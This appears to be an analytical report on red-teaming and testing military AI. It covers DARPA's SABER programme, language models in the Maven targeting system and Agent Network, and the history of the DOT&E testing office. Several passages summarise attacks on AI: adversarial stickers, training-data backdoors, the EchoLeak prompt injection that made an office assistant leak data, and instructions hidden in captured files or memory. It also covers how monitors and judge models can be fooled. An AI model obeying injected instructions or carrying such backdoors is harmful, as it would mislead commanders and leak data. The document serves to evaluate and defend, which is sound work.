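The jamming at Fort Carson tested the drones' radio links, but no public account describes an attack on the software that recognises targets. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called SABER in 2025 to make such tests possible. It pays companies to help build a red team that attacks AI-enabled vehicles and drones in field exercises. The first known contracts date from February 2026, and no results are public.

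### What laboratory attacks leave open

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have demonstrated most attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data completely and can look inside the model. The programme's web page, *SABER*, therefore calls the security risks of battlefield AI in operation "largely unknown".

Researchers have nevertheless fooled AI outdoors. CSET describes how researchers at the Chinese company Tencent put stickers on a road and made a Tesla's autopilot switch into the oncoming lane. Researchers at McAfee used stickers on a speed limit sign to make a car accelerate to 85 miles an hour in a 35-mile zone. But researchers who own the car can study it for months and choose the stretch of road, which an army can seldom do with an enemy's vehicle.

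In its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA treats the success rates of laboratory attacks as an upper bound and asks how close a real enemy could come to them. DARPA also worries that alarming laboratory results could make the Pentagon less willing to adopt AI. SABER could therefore speed up a purchase as well as stop one. If an attack that works 90% of the time in a laboratory works 5% of the time in the field, the buyer has less reason to wait.

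Two earlier programmes concentrated on defence. DARPA's GARD worked on the theory of models that resist deception, and built a testbed to measure how well they do. TrojAI, run by the intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, dealt with hidden triggers in models. Its organisers gave research teams a mixture of clean and tampered models to tell apart. Neither programme aimed to find out whether an enemy could carry out a whole attack on a vehicle in the field.

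A cruder DARPA trial came closer to that. Paul Scharre writes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) that engineers spent six days training a system to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The story rests on a DARPA official's recollection, and the result is weak evidence about later detectors. Still, the Marines beat the system knowing only what they had seen of it during the week.

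### Testing the hypothesis

SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with the latest specialised techniques can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, set this out in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a set of slides for bidders.

DARPA plans to test this by comparing the red team's attacks before and after it receives new tools. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each. In the first, a government team attacks the vehicle with existing tools to set a baseline. Contractors then supply new tools, and the team attacks again in the third, sixth and ninth months.

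A better score in the ninth month would only weakly support the hypothesis, because the team would have had three earlier chances to study the vehicle and might have improved even with the old tools. A fairer test would send two equally skilled teams against the same vehicle in the same week, give the special tools to only one, and randomise the order of their attempts. The Marines suggest a third team of ordinary soldiers, with an afternoon and whatever they can find nearby. If the soldiers do as much damage as the specialists, the tools add little against that vehicle.

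### Four kinds of attack

DARPA groups the techniques into four kinds. Physical attacks change the scene in front of the sensors, for example with decoys or printed patterns. Adversarial AI attacks use inputs or training data designed to make a model err. Cyberattacks break into the computers that hold the data or run the model. Electronic warfare corrupts the sensors or their data feeds with radio or other emissions.

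The red team is supposed to combine these, for example by using information from a break-in to make a physical attack more effective. Bastian's slides mark eight points where an attacker could interfere, from training data collection to a drone's live camera feed. He told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*). In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make the same complaint about the red teams that test generative AI, which they say tend to miss problems caused by a model's interactions with its users and surroundings.

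SABER counts only attacks that work through the AI. The team may break in and alter what the steering software perceives, but it may not simply take over the steering. Ordinary jamming and hacking are out of scope unless they affect the AI. The rule makes sense for research, since the Pentagon already has established methods for testing against ordinary hackers. But a buyer can't treat a good SABER result as proof that a system is secure overall. A truck that resisted every attack in the programme could still stop when somebody jammed its radio, and ordinary flaws in software and networks are often the bigger risk, as the National Academies also found.

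### How much the attackers know

The team receives some general information about the vehicle but no passwords, model files or backdoor in advance, so it has to find its own access. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will also vary how much the team knows. They will include white-box attacks, black-box attacks, gray-box attacks that fall between the two, and hidden-box attacks, in which the team presumably cannot even see the model's answers.

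Comparing attacks made with and without access to the model would show a buyer how much secrecy protects the system. If an attack works only when the team has the model, the buyer should spend money on protecting the model files and the supplier's network. If the attack works just as well without the model, guarding the files won't help, and the developer has to change the sensors or the training.

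The different levels also help to prevent a misleading pass. Suppose the team has a 30% chance of getting poisoned data into a database, the developer has a 50% chance of training on it, and the resulting model then fails in 80% of tests. (DARPA told bidders that it could not guarantee that developers would use the poisoned data.) The whole attack succeeds with probability

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 12%

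An attack that succeeds 12% of the time has a 28% chance of failing in all ten of ten independent attempts (0.88^10). A report of "no successes in ten attempts" could therefore describe a model that fails four times out of five once the data get in. To measure that failure rate, the testers have to grant the access and run the last step separately. The buyer needs both this rate and the overall 12%, because the 12% depends on network security that might be much worse at the next supplier.

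### Two vehicles

SABER has two exercises. The team attacks a self-driving off-road vehicle in one and a small drone with rotors in the other. Both are supposed to be systems the military could deploy within one to three years.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a goal across terrain | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, radar and lidar, which measures distance with a laser | Cameras, possibly thermal imaging |
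| Light | Ambient light and its own | Ambient light only |
| Route | Fairly predictable | Can approach from any direction |
| The red team tries to reduce | Average speed | Mission success rate |

The ground vehicle's multiple sensors should make it harder to deceive, because the team has to consider how an attack affects several of them at once. But a team that knows the vehicle's route can prepare the ground beforehand.

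Bastian argues in the slides that the two systems differ enough for methods developed on them to carry over to new ones, but two systems are too few to show that. They also differ in almost every respect, so if an attack works on the vehicle and fails on the drone, the organisers won't know whether the sensors, the viewing angle or the software made the difference. They would learn more by changing one thing at a time, such as switching off the vehicle's lidar.

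The choice of measures is better. Research papers usually count misread images, but a commander wants to know whether the vehicle arrives. However, average speed alone can fail to show a crash. If a vehicle normally covers 10 km at 20 km/h and a false obstacle holds it up for ten minutes, its average speed falls to 15 km/h. If the attack instead makes it overlook a real ditch at the 9 km mark, its average up to the crash is still 20 km/h. The organisers would have to score an unfinished run as zero or report crashes separately.

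### A score that rewards cheap attacks

DARPA combines harm, time and cost into one measure of the red team's effectiveness:

*R* = 1 / (*θ*_P·*P* + *θ*_T·*T* + *θ*_C·*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so 0.75 means that the vehicle keeps three-quarters of its speed. *T* and *C* are the time and money needed to prepare and deliver the attack, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The weights *θ* add up to one and can differ between the exercises. DARPA wants *R* to rise above the baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth. (For the drone, Bastian's slides put the mission failure rate in the numerator of *P*. Taken literally, that would lower the score whenever an attack worked, so the definition in DARPA's call is the safer one.)

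The invented figures below give harm, time and cost equal weight.

| Attack | *P* | *T* | *C* | *R* | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.43 | |
| Much more harmful | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.00 | +40% |
| No more harmful, but twice as fast and half the price | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.00 | +40% |
| Crude trick | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.75 | +163% |

The red team could meet DARPA's final target by working faster and more cheaply, without slowing the vehicle any further. This is reasonable for a score that describes attackers, because an enemy will use a cheap attack more often. But the score is a poor guide for a buyer, who needs to see *P* by itself. The last row also shows that the formula credits a cardboard box for its low cost. If the specialists' tools still score higher, that would be fairly strong evidence for them.

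### What DARPA has bought so far

DARPA planned to start SABER in November 2025 but awarded the first known contracts in February 2026. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists one for Lockheed Martin, worth up to $4.7 million and running from February 2026 to January 2028. DARPA received 51 bids for it. BAE Systems received $3.9 million on 1 February, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

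The published plan allows four months for preparation, nine for each exercise and two for wrapping up. Counting from February 2026, the ground vehicle's exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone's from March to November 2027. On that schedule, the four ground experiments would fall in June, August and November 2026 and in February 2027. DARPA has published no results from any of them, so there is no public evidence yet on whether the hypothesis is correct.

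The delay may already have mattered to buyers. In an FAQ question, one bidder assumed that the ground vehicle comes from RACER, a DARPA programme for off-road driving software, and DARPA did not correct this. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reported that in January 2026 DARPA declared RACER's testing complete and its software ready for military and commercial users. If the bidder was right, DARPA was offering the software to military units before its own red team had contracts to attack it.

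SABER also doesn't pay for repairs. DARPA told bidders it was "not interested in defense", although the red team will share what it learns with the vehicles' developers. Someone else has to fund any fix, and a programme office that has already spent its budget may leave the weakness in place. A buyer could avoid this by withholding part of the price until the developer has fixed what the red team found and the team has attacked again.

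### What a red team can establish

A successful attack proves that the tested version of a system has a weakness under the test conditions, but a failed attack proves much less, because the team may have lacked time, skill or luck. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI (2024)* proposes that organisers decide beforehand which system they are examining, what kind of attacker they assume and what counts as success. Without those details, a buyer can't tell whether a system withstood the attack because it is robust or because the test was easy.

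Software testers have long estimated how many faults a search has missed by planting some and counting how many the searchers find. Suppose the organisers hide ten faults in a copy of a drone's software, and the red team finds eight of them along with 12 genuine weaknesses. If it finds genuine weaknesses at the same rate, there are about 15 in total and it has missed three. If it finds only four of the planted faults and the same 12 genuine weaknesses, the estimated total rises to 30, with 18 undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones.

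The National Academies recommend planting a fault for a different purpose. Because testers can't try every possible trigger for a backdoor, the Academies suggest adding a monitor, a separate program that tracks the model's performance in use and responds when it drops. Testers then make the model fail with a simulated backdoor and check whether the monitor detects the failure, so nobody has to guess the enemy's trigger. This works for attacks that degrade performance generally, but a backdoor that hides one type of vehicle on one day might not lower performance enough for the monitor to respond.

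Testers should also count how often the monitor gives false alarms. If it catches 90% of planted faults but raises an alarm on 10% of normal missions, and one mission in 1,000 involves a real backdoor, fewer than one alarm in 100 will be genuine, and crews would soon learn to ignore the monitor. According to CSET, Neal Ziring, technical director of the National Security Agency's cybersecurity directorate, told a webinar that research on detecting attacks was "far less mature" than research on carrying them out.

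Red-team findings also go out of date. The National Academies expected attacks on AI to evolve as quickly as attacks on networks did in the early 2000s, before defenders developed broader protections. SABER will finish in early 2028, near the end of the period when the systems it set out to assess could enter service. Its most lasting product may be the toolkit, which other testers could use on new models and extend with new attacks. Bastian's long-term goal is software that takes a description of a system and recommends attacks to try.

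Secrecy makes the findings less useful to other buyers. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication. These restrictions are reasonable, since a detailed report would show an enemy how to defeat the vehicle, but they also mean that an allied army considering similar software, or a small company making the same mistake, would learn nothing. DARPA could publish how much performance each system lost at each level of access without describing the attacks. Techniques classified above Secret are out of scope, so the exercises may leave out some of the strongest attacks a major power could attempt.

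The most practical limit is the number of systems one team can examine. The final of the second Gauntlet had 23 entries. At a week each, they would take one team 23 weeks, almost the whole interval between contests, and SABER spends four separate weeks on each of its systems. The Pentagon could have the team first examine components that many weapons share, such as a guidance module fitted to several types of drone, and leave simpler trials with nets, paint and jammers to the programme offices.

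The Pentagon could afford more teams. The three known contracts total about $12.6 million, excluding the government's own team and the test sites. That is roughly 5% of what 60,000 Gauntlet drones would cost without munitions. Trained people and suitable places may be harder to find than money. Bastian's slides list four things the Pentagon lacked in March 2025: adequate tools, procedures for using them, a test ground for combined attacks, and rules for certifying AI red teams. The Pentagon's 2024 test manual had already called for attacks with poisoned data and evasion, so until at least March 2025 testers had instructions to attack AI without adequate means of doing so.

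SABER covers only military AI models that interpret sensor data. DARPA chose these because it expected them to spread first in near-term weapons, and it told bidders that language models were out of scope.

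## Language models in US targeting and command

DARPA left language models out of SABER, but US forces were already using them in war. The models run inside the Maven Smart System, the targeting and command software that the military relied on in its 2026 campaign against Iran. An opponent can interfere with such a system through the information it processes, some of which comes from places the opponent controls. Researchers have made several such attacks work on commercial software. It is unknown whether they would work on Maven, and common test methods could give the wrong answer.

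### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017, and its first main task was spotting targets in drone video. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the current system as a map that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals with the positions of friendly forces. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

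Vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target. In the same program, a user selects a target, compares nearby aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, then orders the attack and watches the result. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, about 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war.

Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Staff used to move detections between such systems by hand, which was slow but gave them a chance to notice mistakes at each transfer. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had over 100,000 users in September, up from about 20,000 in May 2025. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related command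 platform.

Language models let Maven's users ask questions in ordinary English, summarise documents they upload, and look for patterns across thousands of detections from the vision models. Users can also build their own AI assistants. One unnamed official estimated that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The estimate does not cover accuracy.

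### What the models did in Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign that began on 28 February 2026, and about 13,000 in 38 days. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the military used Maven to conduct these strikes "across the entire battle space", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Although Maven's involvement is well documented, the role of language models in the strikes is not.

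The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. A source told CBS News that Claude, Anthropic's language model, mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting process. Both accounts could be right, because Maven also contains vision models and a program that ranks weapons for each strike. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets. But a target list from Maven does not show that Claude chose the targets, and Forecast International writes in *AI in Iran* (2026) that it is a mistake to treat Claude as the main driver.

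In June, Stanley credited a different model, xAI's Grok, with helping US forces to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in four days. C4ISRNet (2026) noted that he did not explain how operators used it. He made the statement to support the government's attempt to dismiss a lawsuit against a power plant that serves xAI's data centres, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance. CSIS names only Claude as the model behind Maven's language features. Grok may have been used in another part of the process, but no public account reconciles the two claims.

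Usage figures don't show how many decisions the models influenced either. Maven's users went through about 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) on one day of the campaign, or up to 60 million pages by the conversion in Stanley's court statement. At that volume, staff can't have read most of the text the models processed.

On the first day, a US strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Breaking Defense attributes the strike to out-of-date intelligence, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the building had once been part of a military complex. No public evidence connects a language model to the choice of target. But the strike suggests that a wrong entry can pass through the whole process even if no enemy planted it. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed, so no error rate is public.

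### From one supplier to eight

Before 2026, Anthropic was the only company whose frontier model ran on the Pentagon's classified networks. During contract talks, it refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude because it wanted to keep restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. Anthropic is challenging the label in court.

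On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, and added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). Several of the eight mainly sell cloud computing or chips, so the number of competing frontier models is smaller. As of September, officials expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

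Using several suppliers protects against deception only if the software compares their models' answers. Suppose a false document fools each of three models 10% of the time, independently. If Maven sends the document to one model, the deception still works 10% of the time. If it acts only when all three agree, the rate falls to 0.1%, but if it accepts a warning from any of them, the rate rises to 27%. The real benefit of requiring all three to agree is probably smaller, because the companies train their models on much of the same public text. If Claude is replaced, what staff learned about its mistakes may not apply to its successors.

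### Agent Network

On 25 June, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, one of the seven projects in its January strategy. Its agents are AI programs that pursue a goal over many steps, choosing which tools and sources to use. The Department of War says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The main contractors are Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra.

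The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", but a commander who chooses among five options still relies on the agents to find the right five. If a false report leads the agents to omit the best option, nothing on the screen will show that it is missing.

A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). The article adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The launch announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but gave no results, and outsiders may find it harder to learn of any. The Pentagon's AI office took a new name in November, and experts urged it to publish as much as it used to (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s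 frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

### Four ways to feed it falsehoods

Staged activity can deceive a command system even if its vision models make no mistakes. If an opponent drove 30 real lorries to an empty warehouse every night for two weeks, the vision models could label every lorry correctly, but a language model used to find patterns might still identify the warehouse as an ammunition depot. A human analyst might make the same mistake. The nearest public demonstration is the Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, where AI-assisted targeting selected decoys and imitated units as targets, but the account doesn't describe the software. No public test shows how a language model in a military system responds to staged patterns.

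False reports are most convincing when they appear to confirm one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a building is a command post, and that a report calling it one is four times as likely if it is a command post as if it is not. Three independent reports raise the chance to 88%. If all three repeat one planted rumour, they should count as one report, and the chance is 31%. A model that summarises hundreds of reports has to detect when they share a source, which an opponent will try to hide.

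Models can also invent details. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark in which leading models, when asked about things that don't exist, made up answers as much as 94% of the time. An opponent could mention an imaginary brigade in radio traffic, and the model might invent a history for it. But the models in that benchmark are now old, and its questions tested recall, whereas Maven supplies its models with documents. No published test measures how often planted reports mislead Maven.

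*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on poisoned training data. It showed that about 250 planted documents could install a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and frontier models are much larger than those tested. An opponent would want a subtler effect, such as making a model play down one type of missile launcher. Nobody has publicly shown such a backdoor in a military language model.

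An opponent can also poison an agent's memory or the documents it consults, without needing access to its training. Researchers demonstrated this on civilian agents in 2024, in work cited in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026).

In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used commercial office assistant. One email with hidden instructions could make Copilot send internal data to the attacker without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Richard and colleagues also cite separate research from 2024 in which injected instructions spread from one language model to another.

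Stealing data this way from a classified network would be harder, because the model may have no way to send data out. But an opponent who only wants to corrupt a summary doesn't need to get data out. It could hide instructions in files that it expects US forces to capture, or on web pages that analysts collect. There is no public record of a successful injection against Maven or any other fielded military command system. That is weak evidence that these systems are safe, since neither the attacker nor the Pentagon would have much reason to announce one.

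### Eight assumptions behind the tests

Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence current tests can justify in agentic command systems such as Agent Network. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, and found eight assumptions in four groups.

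| Group | What testers assume | Why agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | A sample of cases can represent the system's behaviour | Agents put together new sequences of actions |
| | Testers know what inputs the system will receive | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| | The connected tools and databases are fixed | The set can grow after deployment |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
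| | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Memory changes behaviour with no new software version |
| | The goal stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Parts behave in combination as they did alone | Agents send one another free text written during the task |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it | Agents work fast, in large numbers, and change over time |

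Testing single steps is not enough for long tasks, because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one error spoils the result, it completes a 50-step task correctly only 61% of the time (0.99^50). Combining agents can also create new weaknesses. In one experiment the study cites, attacks on either of two models alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but an attacker who used the models together got unsafe output 43% of the time.

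The study's main argument is about how testers draw conclusions about a deployed system from test results. They need a claim about the system, evidence from trials, and an argument that the evidence applies in the field. Richard and colleagues think that agents mostly weaken this last argument, so accurate test results can still be poor evidence about the system that troops are using.

The study infers these problems from descriptions of tests and agents, without a trial on a command system. It also acknowledges that classified programmes may already have better methods. It is therefore a good guide to what testers should check, but it can't show that Agent Network fails.

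### How a passed test can mislead a navy

In one of the study's scenarios, an agent tracks the ships around a naval task group. It combines radar, aircraft, submarine sonar and allied reports, decides which sources to ask for more information, and keeps its memory from one watch to the next. The numbers and the disguised warship below are invented additions to the scenario.

Before deployment, testers give the agent 200 situations, each starting with an empty memory. It identifies the ships correctly in 190 of them, or 95%, and passes because the requirement is 90%.

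A warship sending no identification signal copies the route of a merchant ship that an AI agent detected earlier. When the warship appears on radar, the agent reasonably infers from its course that it is the same merchant ship and saves the label "merchant".

Four hours later, a new officer takes over and sees the label. Nothing shows that the agent inferred it without confirmation from a sensor. When the agent then looks for gaps in its picture, it treats this contact as identified and sends an aircraft to examine others. When a second vessel joins the warship, the agent uses the warship's label as evidence that the second vessel is harmless too.

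Nobody has changed the software, so the navy's rules don't require a new test. The records still list its accuracy as 95%. That figure was correct for an agent with an empty memory, but the agent now in use has days of its own conclusions in memory.

If 95% of the labels are correct at first, 2% of the correct ones become wrong during each four-hour watch, and nobody corrects them, accuracy falls below 90% after 12 hours and to 66% after three days (0.95 × 0.98^18). Human crews also pass on mistaken assumptions, so a fair trial would measure theirs too. But a relieving officer can ask a colleague how he knows that a ship is a merchant, whereas this agent has not stored the basis for its label.

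A better test would start some trials with memory the agent had built up over several days, including planted errors. Richard and colleagues also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and giving it a sample of the same live inputs. If the two systems' outputs begin to differ, testers know that the agent's memory has changed its behaviour, although the frozen copy is not necessarily right.

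### Claims that tests can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that public methods can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command". They think testers could support narrower claims once the methods mature. The examples in the table are invented.

| Narrower claim | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works within a defined role and setting | It summarises reports in three languages but does not propose targets | The enemy can create situations outside the defined setting |
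| The whole path is sound, not only the answer | Each option rests on sources that the agent actually read | Experts must check many steps |
| Separate software enforces certain rules | No target goes forward on the word of a single source | A commander's intent is hard to write as a rule |
| Testers know how much results vary between runs | The same inputs give the same first choice in 95% of runs | Variation can change as memory grows |

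The rule in the third claim looks the most useful against planted information, because it doesn't depend on the model detecting the deception. A single injected document could not put a building on a target list. The rule would not stop an opponent who supplied both a false report and a convoy of lorries, but it would make the deception harder.

Testers could save a great deal of expert time by using another language model to check the agent's path, but that model would also need testing. In 2026 research that the study cites, changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the false-positive rates of such models by up to 90%.

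Because some evidence can come only from use, Richard and colleagues want test results to have an expiry date and a named person to be responsible for what remains uncertain. They largely leave supervisability for later work, so the study doesn't show how to test whether an officer can really overrule the agents. This is a serious gap because the Pentagon's assurances about Agent Network depend heavily on commanders staying in charge.

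### How much testing fits into 30 days

Many of these tests would fit within the January strategy's 30-day target for new models. A team could run 50 situations 20 times each, for a total of 1,000 runs. At half an hour per run and ten runs at a time, this would take 50 hours. If an expert spent 15 minutes reviewing each run, six people could review them all in about a week. That would leave time for a short red-team attack. Testing this short would not show how an agent's memory develops over several months or how an opponent adapts. SABER allows nine months for each exercise.

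The Pentagon argues for speed by pointing to how slow the old process is. Stanley told a conference in September that getting from a call for proposals to permission to run software on military networks "could be 18 months". He called the traditional way "the most risky course of action". Much of that time goes on contracts and paperwork, so the Pentagon could save months without shortening any tests.

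Keeping an old model in service also has risks. Its weaknesses become better known over time, and opponents can practise on the public version while their own tools improve. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said he is concerned about new models that could serve as "cyber weapons" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). A military that spends a year testing each model would face attackers with newer AI than its own.

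A hypothetical example shows when it is worth delaying a new model to test it. Hidden instructions succeed 10% of the time against the old model, 2% against a sound new model, and 50% against a seriously flawed one. The military needs a model for the next 180 days and uses the old one during any testing. A test always finds the flaw if there is one, in which case the military keeps the old model. If *p* is the probability that the new model is flawed, testing lowers the attacks' expected success rate over the 180 days as long as it takes less than 900*p*/(1 − *p*) days.

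| Chance of a serious flaw | Longest test worth waiting for |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9 days |
| 2% | 18 days |
| 5% | 47 days |
| 15% | 159 days |

On these figures, 30 days is the right limit only if the chance of a serious flaw is about 3%. A minor update to a familiar model might carry a risk that low, but a model from a new supplier, connected to tools it has never used, probably carries a higher one.

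The Pentagon could also start earlier by asking suppliers for access before public release. After 30 days, it could run the new model alongside the old one on the same live reports, with staff acting only on the old model's answers. Testers could examine each case where the two disagreed, and troops would have the new model ready if somebody found a serious weakness in the old one.

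## The US weapons-testing office and the cuts of 2025

The US Army bought weapons that picked targets by computer long before it had language models. One of them, the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, did badly in realistic tests in 1985, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it. Such failures led Congress to create DOT&E, the independent testing office. Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the office's civilian posts by about three-quarters in 2025.

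### The Sergeant York

In the 1970s, the Army worried about the Soviet Mi-24 helicopter, which could rise from behind trees and fire guided missiles at tanks from beyond the range of American guns. To get a better gun quickly, the Army told companies to build from existing parts, supervised them lightly, and ordered production in 1982, before it had finished realistic testing. Ford Aerospace mounted two 40 mm guns on an old tank chassis and added a radar derived from the one in the F-16 fighter.

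The gun's computer sorted radar contacts by type, ranked them by threat and turned the guns toward the highest-ranked one. The gunner then decided whether to fire. Engineers wrote the rules by hand, without machine learning, but the system still had trouble with false targets. At a demonstration in 1982, the guns reportedly swung toward the stand where senior officers were sitting. In another often-repeated story, the radar locked on to a latrine's ventilation fan.

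In 1985, crews used the gun to defend tank units in mock battles and fired live rounds at drones. DOT&E concluded that the gun was better than its predecessor but did not adequately protect the troops around it and was out of action too often. By then, Soviet helicopters could also fire from beyond the gun's range of about 4 km. In the gun's defense, the Army had never asked for a longer range.

Critics said the live-fire tests were too easy. Testers had fitted the drones with reflectors, which made them easier for the radar to find, and safety officers had blown up a drone that the gun had not destroyed. The Army answered that small drones needed reflectors to resemble full-size aircraft, and that officers had to destroy a damaged drone before it flew off the range. Both explanations are plausible, but the Army wanted to buy the gun and so had an interest in defending the test.

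Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun that August. The Army had received only a few dozen of the 618 it planned to buy.

### What DOT&E can and cannot block

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, with a Senate vote of 91 to 5. This was two years before the gun was cancelled, so Congress was responding to the gun's early failures, not to the final tests. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), also cites the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, so a service that wants a weapon does not control what Congress hears about it.

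The military services' own test agencies run most operational tests. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) decides whether the test plans for programmes on its oversight list are adequate, watches the tests and writes an independent evaluation. A major programme cannot go into full-rate production until DOT&E has reported on its initial operational test.

However, the law does not require the report to be favourable, so DOT&E can insist on a test but has to rely on others to act on the result. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes an infrared sensor for the Navy's F/A-18 fighter that averaged 12 hours between failures after two software updates, against a requirement of 40. DOT&E reported in February 2025 that the sensor was not operationally suitable, and the Navy put it into full-rate production in June. The Navy may have had good reasons, since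 the sensor could detect relevant targets at useful ranges.

DOT&E can also insist on better tests, although it seldom refuses a plan outright. In fiscal year 2025, it approved 87 individual test plans and 28 broader test strategies, and rejected one of each. It often attached conditions, such as testing in more environments or against jamming and other threats that do not rely on explosives.

### The rules for testing AI

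The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems to include attacks such as data poisoning and evasion. These tests examine how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. When testing the model itself, testers "may" examine its performance under attack, but the manual does not require it.

Test plans must also allow for conditions that push a system outside its expected limits, including malicious data. Testers must check whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. After the system is fielded, they must support ways of detecting changes in incoming data and of returning to an earlier version if a model starts to perform badly.

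These requirements are sensible, but the manual sets no minimum number or strength of attacks and no pass mark. A programme could test one weak form of poisoning and report that it had complied. Someone with enough expertise has to reject such a plan, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) gives DOT&E that role only for programmes on its oversight list. The Barrier Removal Board created by the January 2026 strategy could also waive many of the rules.

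Besides generative AI, the manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, guided by a score. The Department of Defense (2025) has since added a guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems, but it covers an earlier stage of testing than the manual does.

### What the latest annual report says

DOT&E's annual report, published in March 2026, covers the year to September 2025. The office evaluated 28 systems and lacked the data to fully assess ten of them. It judged the effectiveness of 11 and found that four, or 36%, were effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. This is weak evidence of a decline, because if the true rate were still 53%, DOT&E would find four or fewer of 11 systems effective about one time in five. The nine-year figure is more useful to a buyer. Over that period, nearly half of the systems that DOT&E had enough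 evidence to judge were not fully effective.

The report describes some early work on AI but gives no results for it. DOT&E's intelligence unit is building models of AI-driven threats to use in electronic warfare tests. Another unit can imitate an enemy that uses lasers to degrade the lidar of an autonomous Army vehicle. A separate project is testing procedures for staff who summarise documents with language models, to make sure that saving time does not reduce accuracy.

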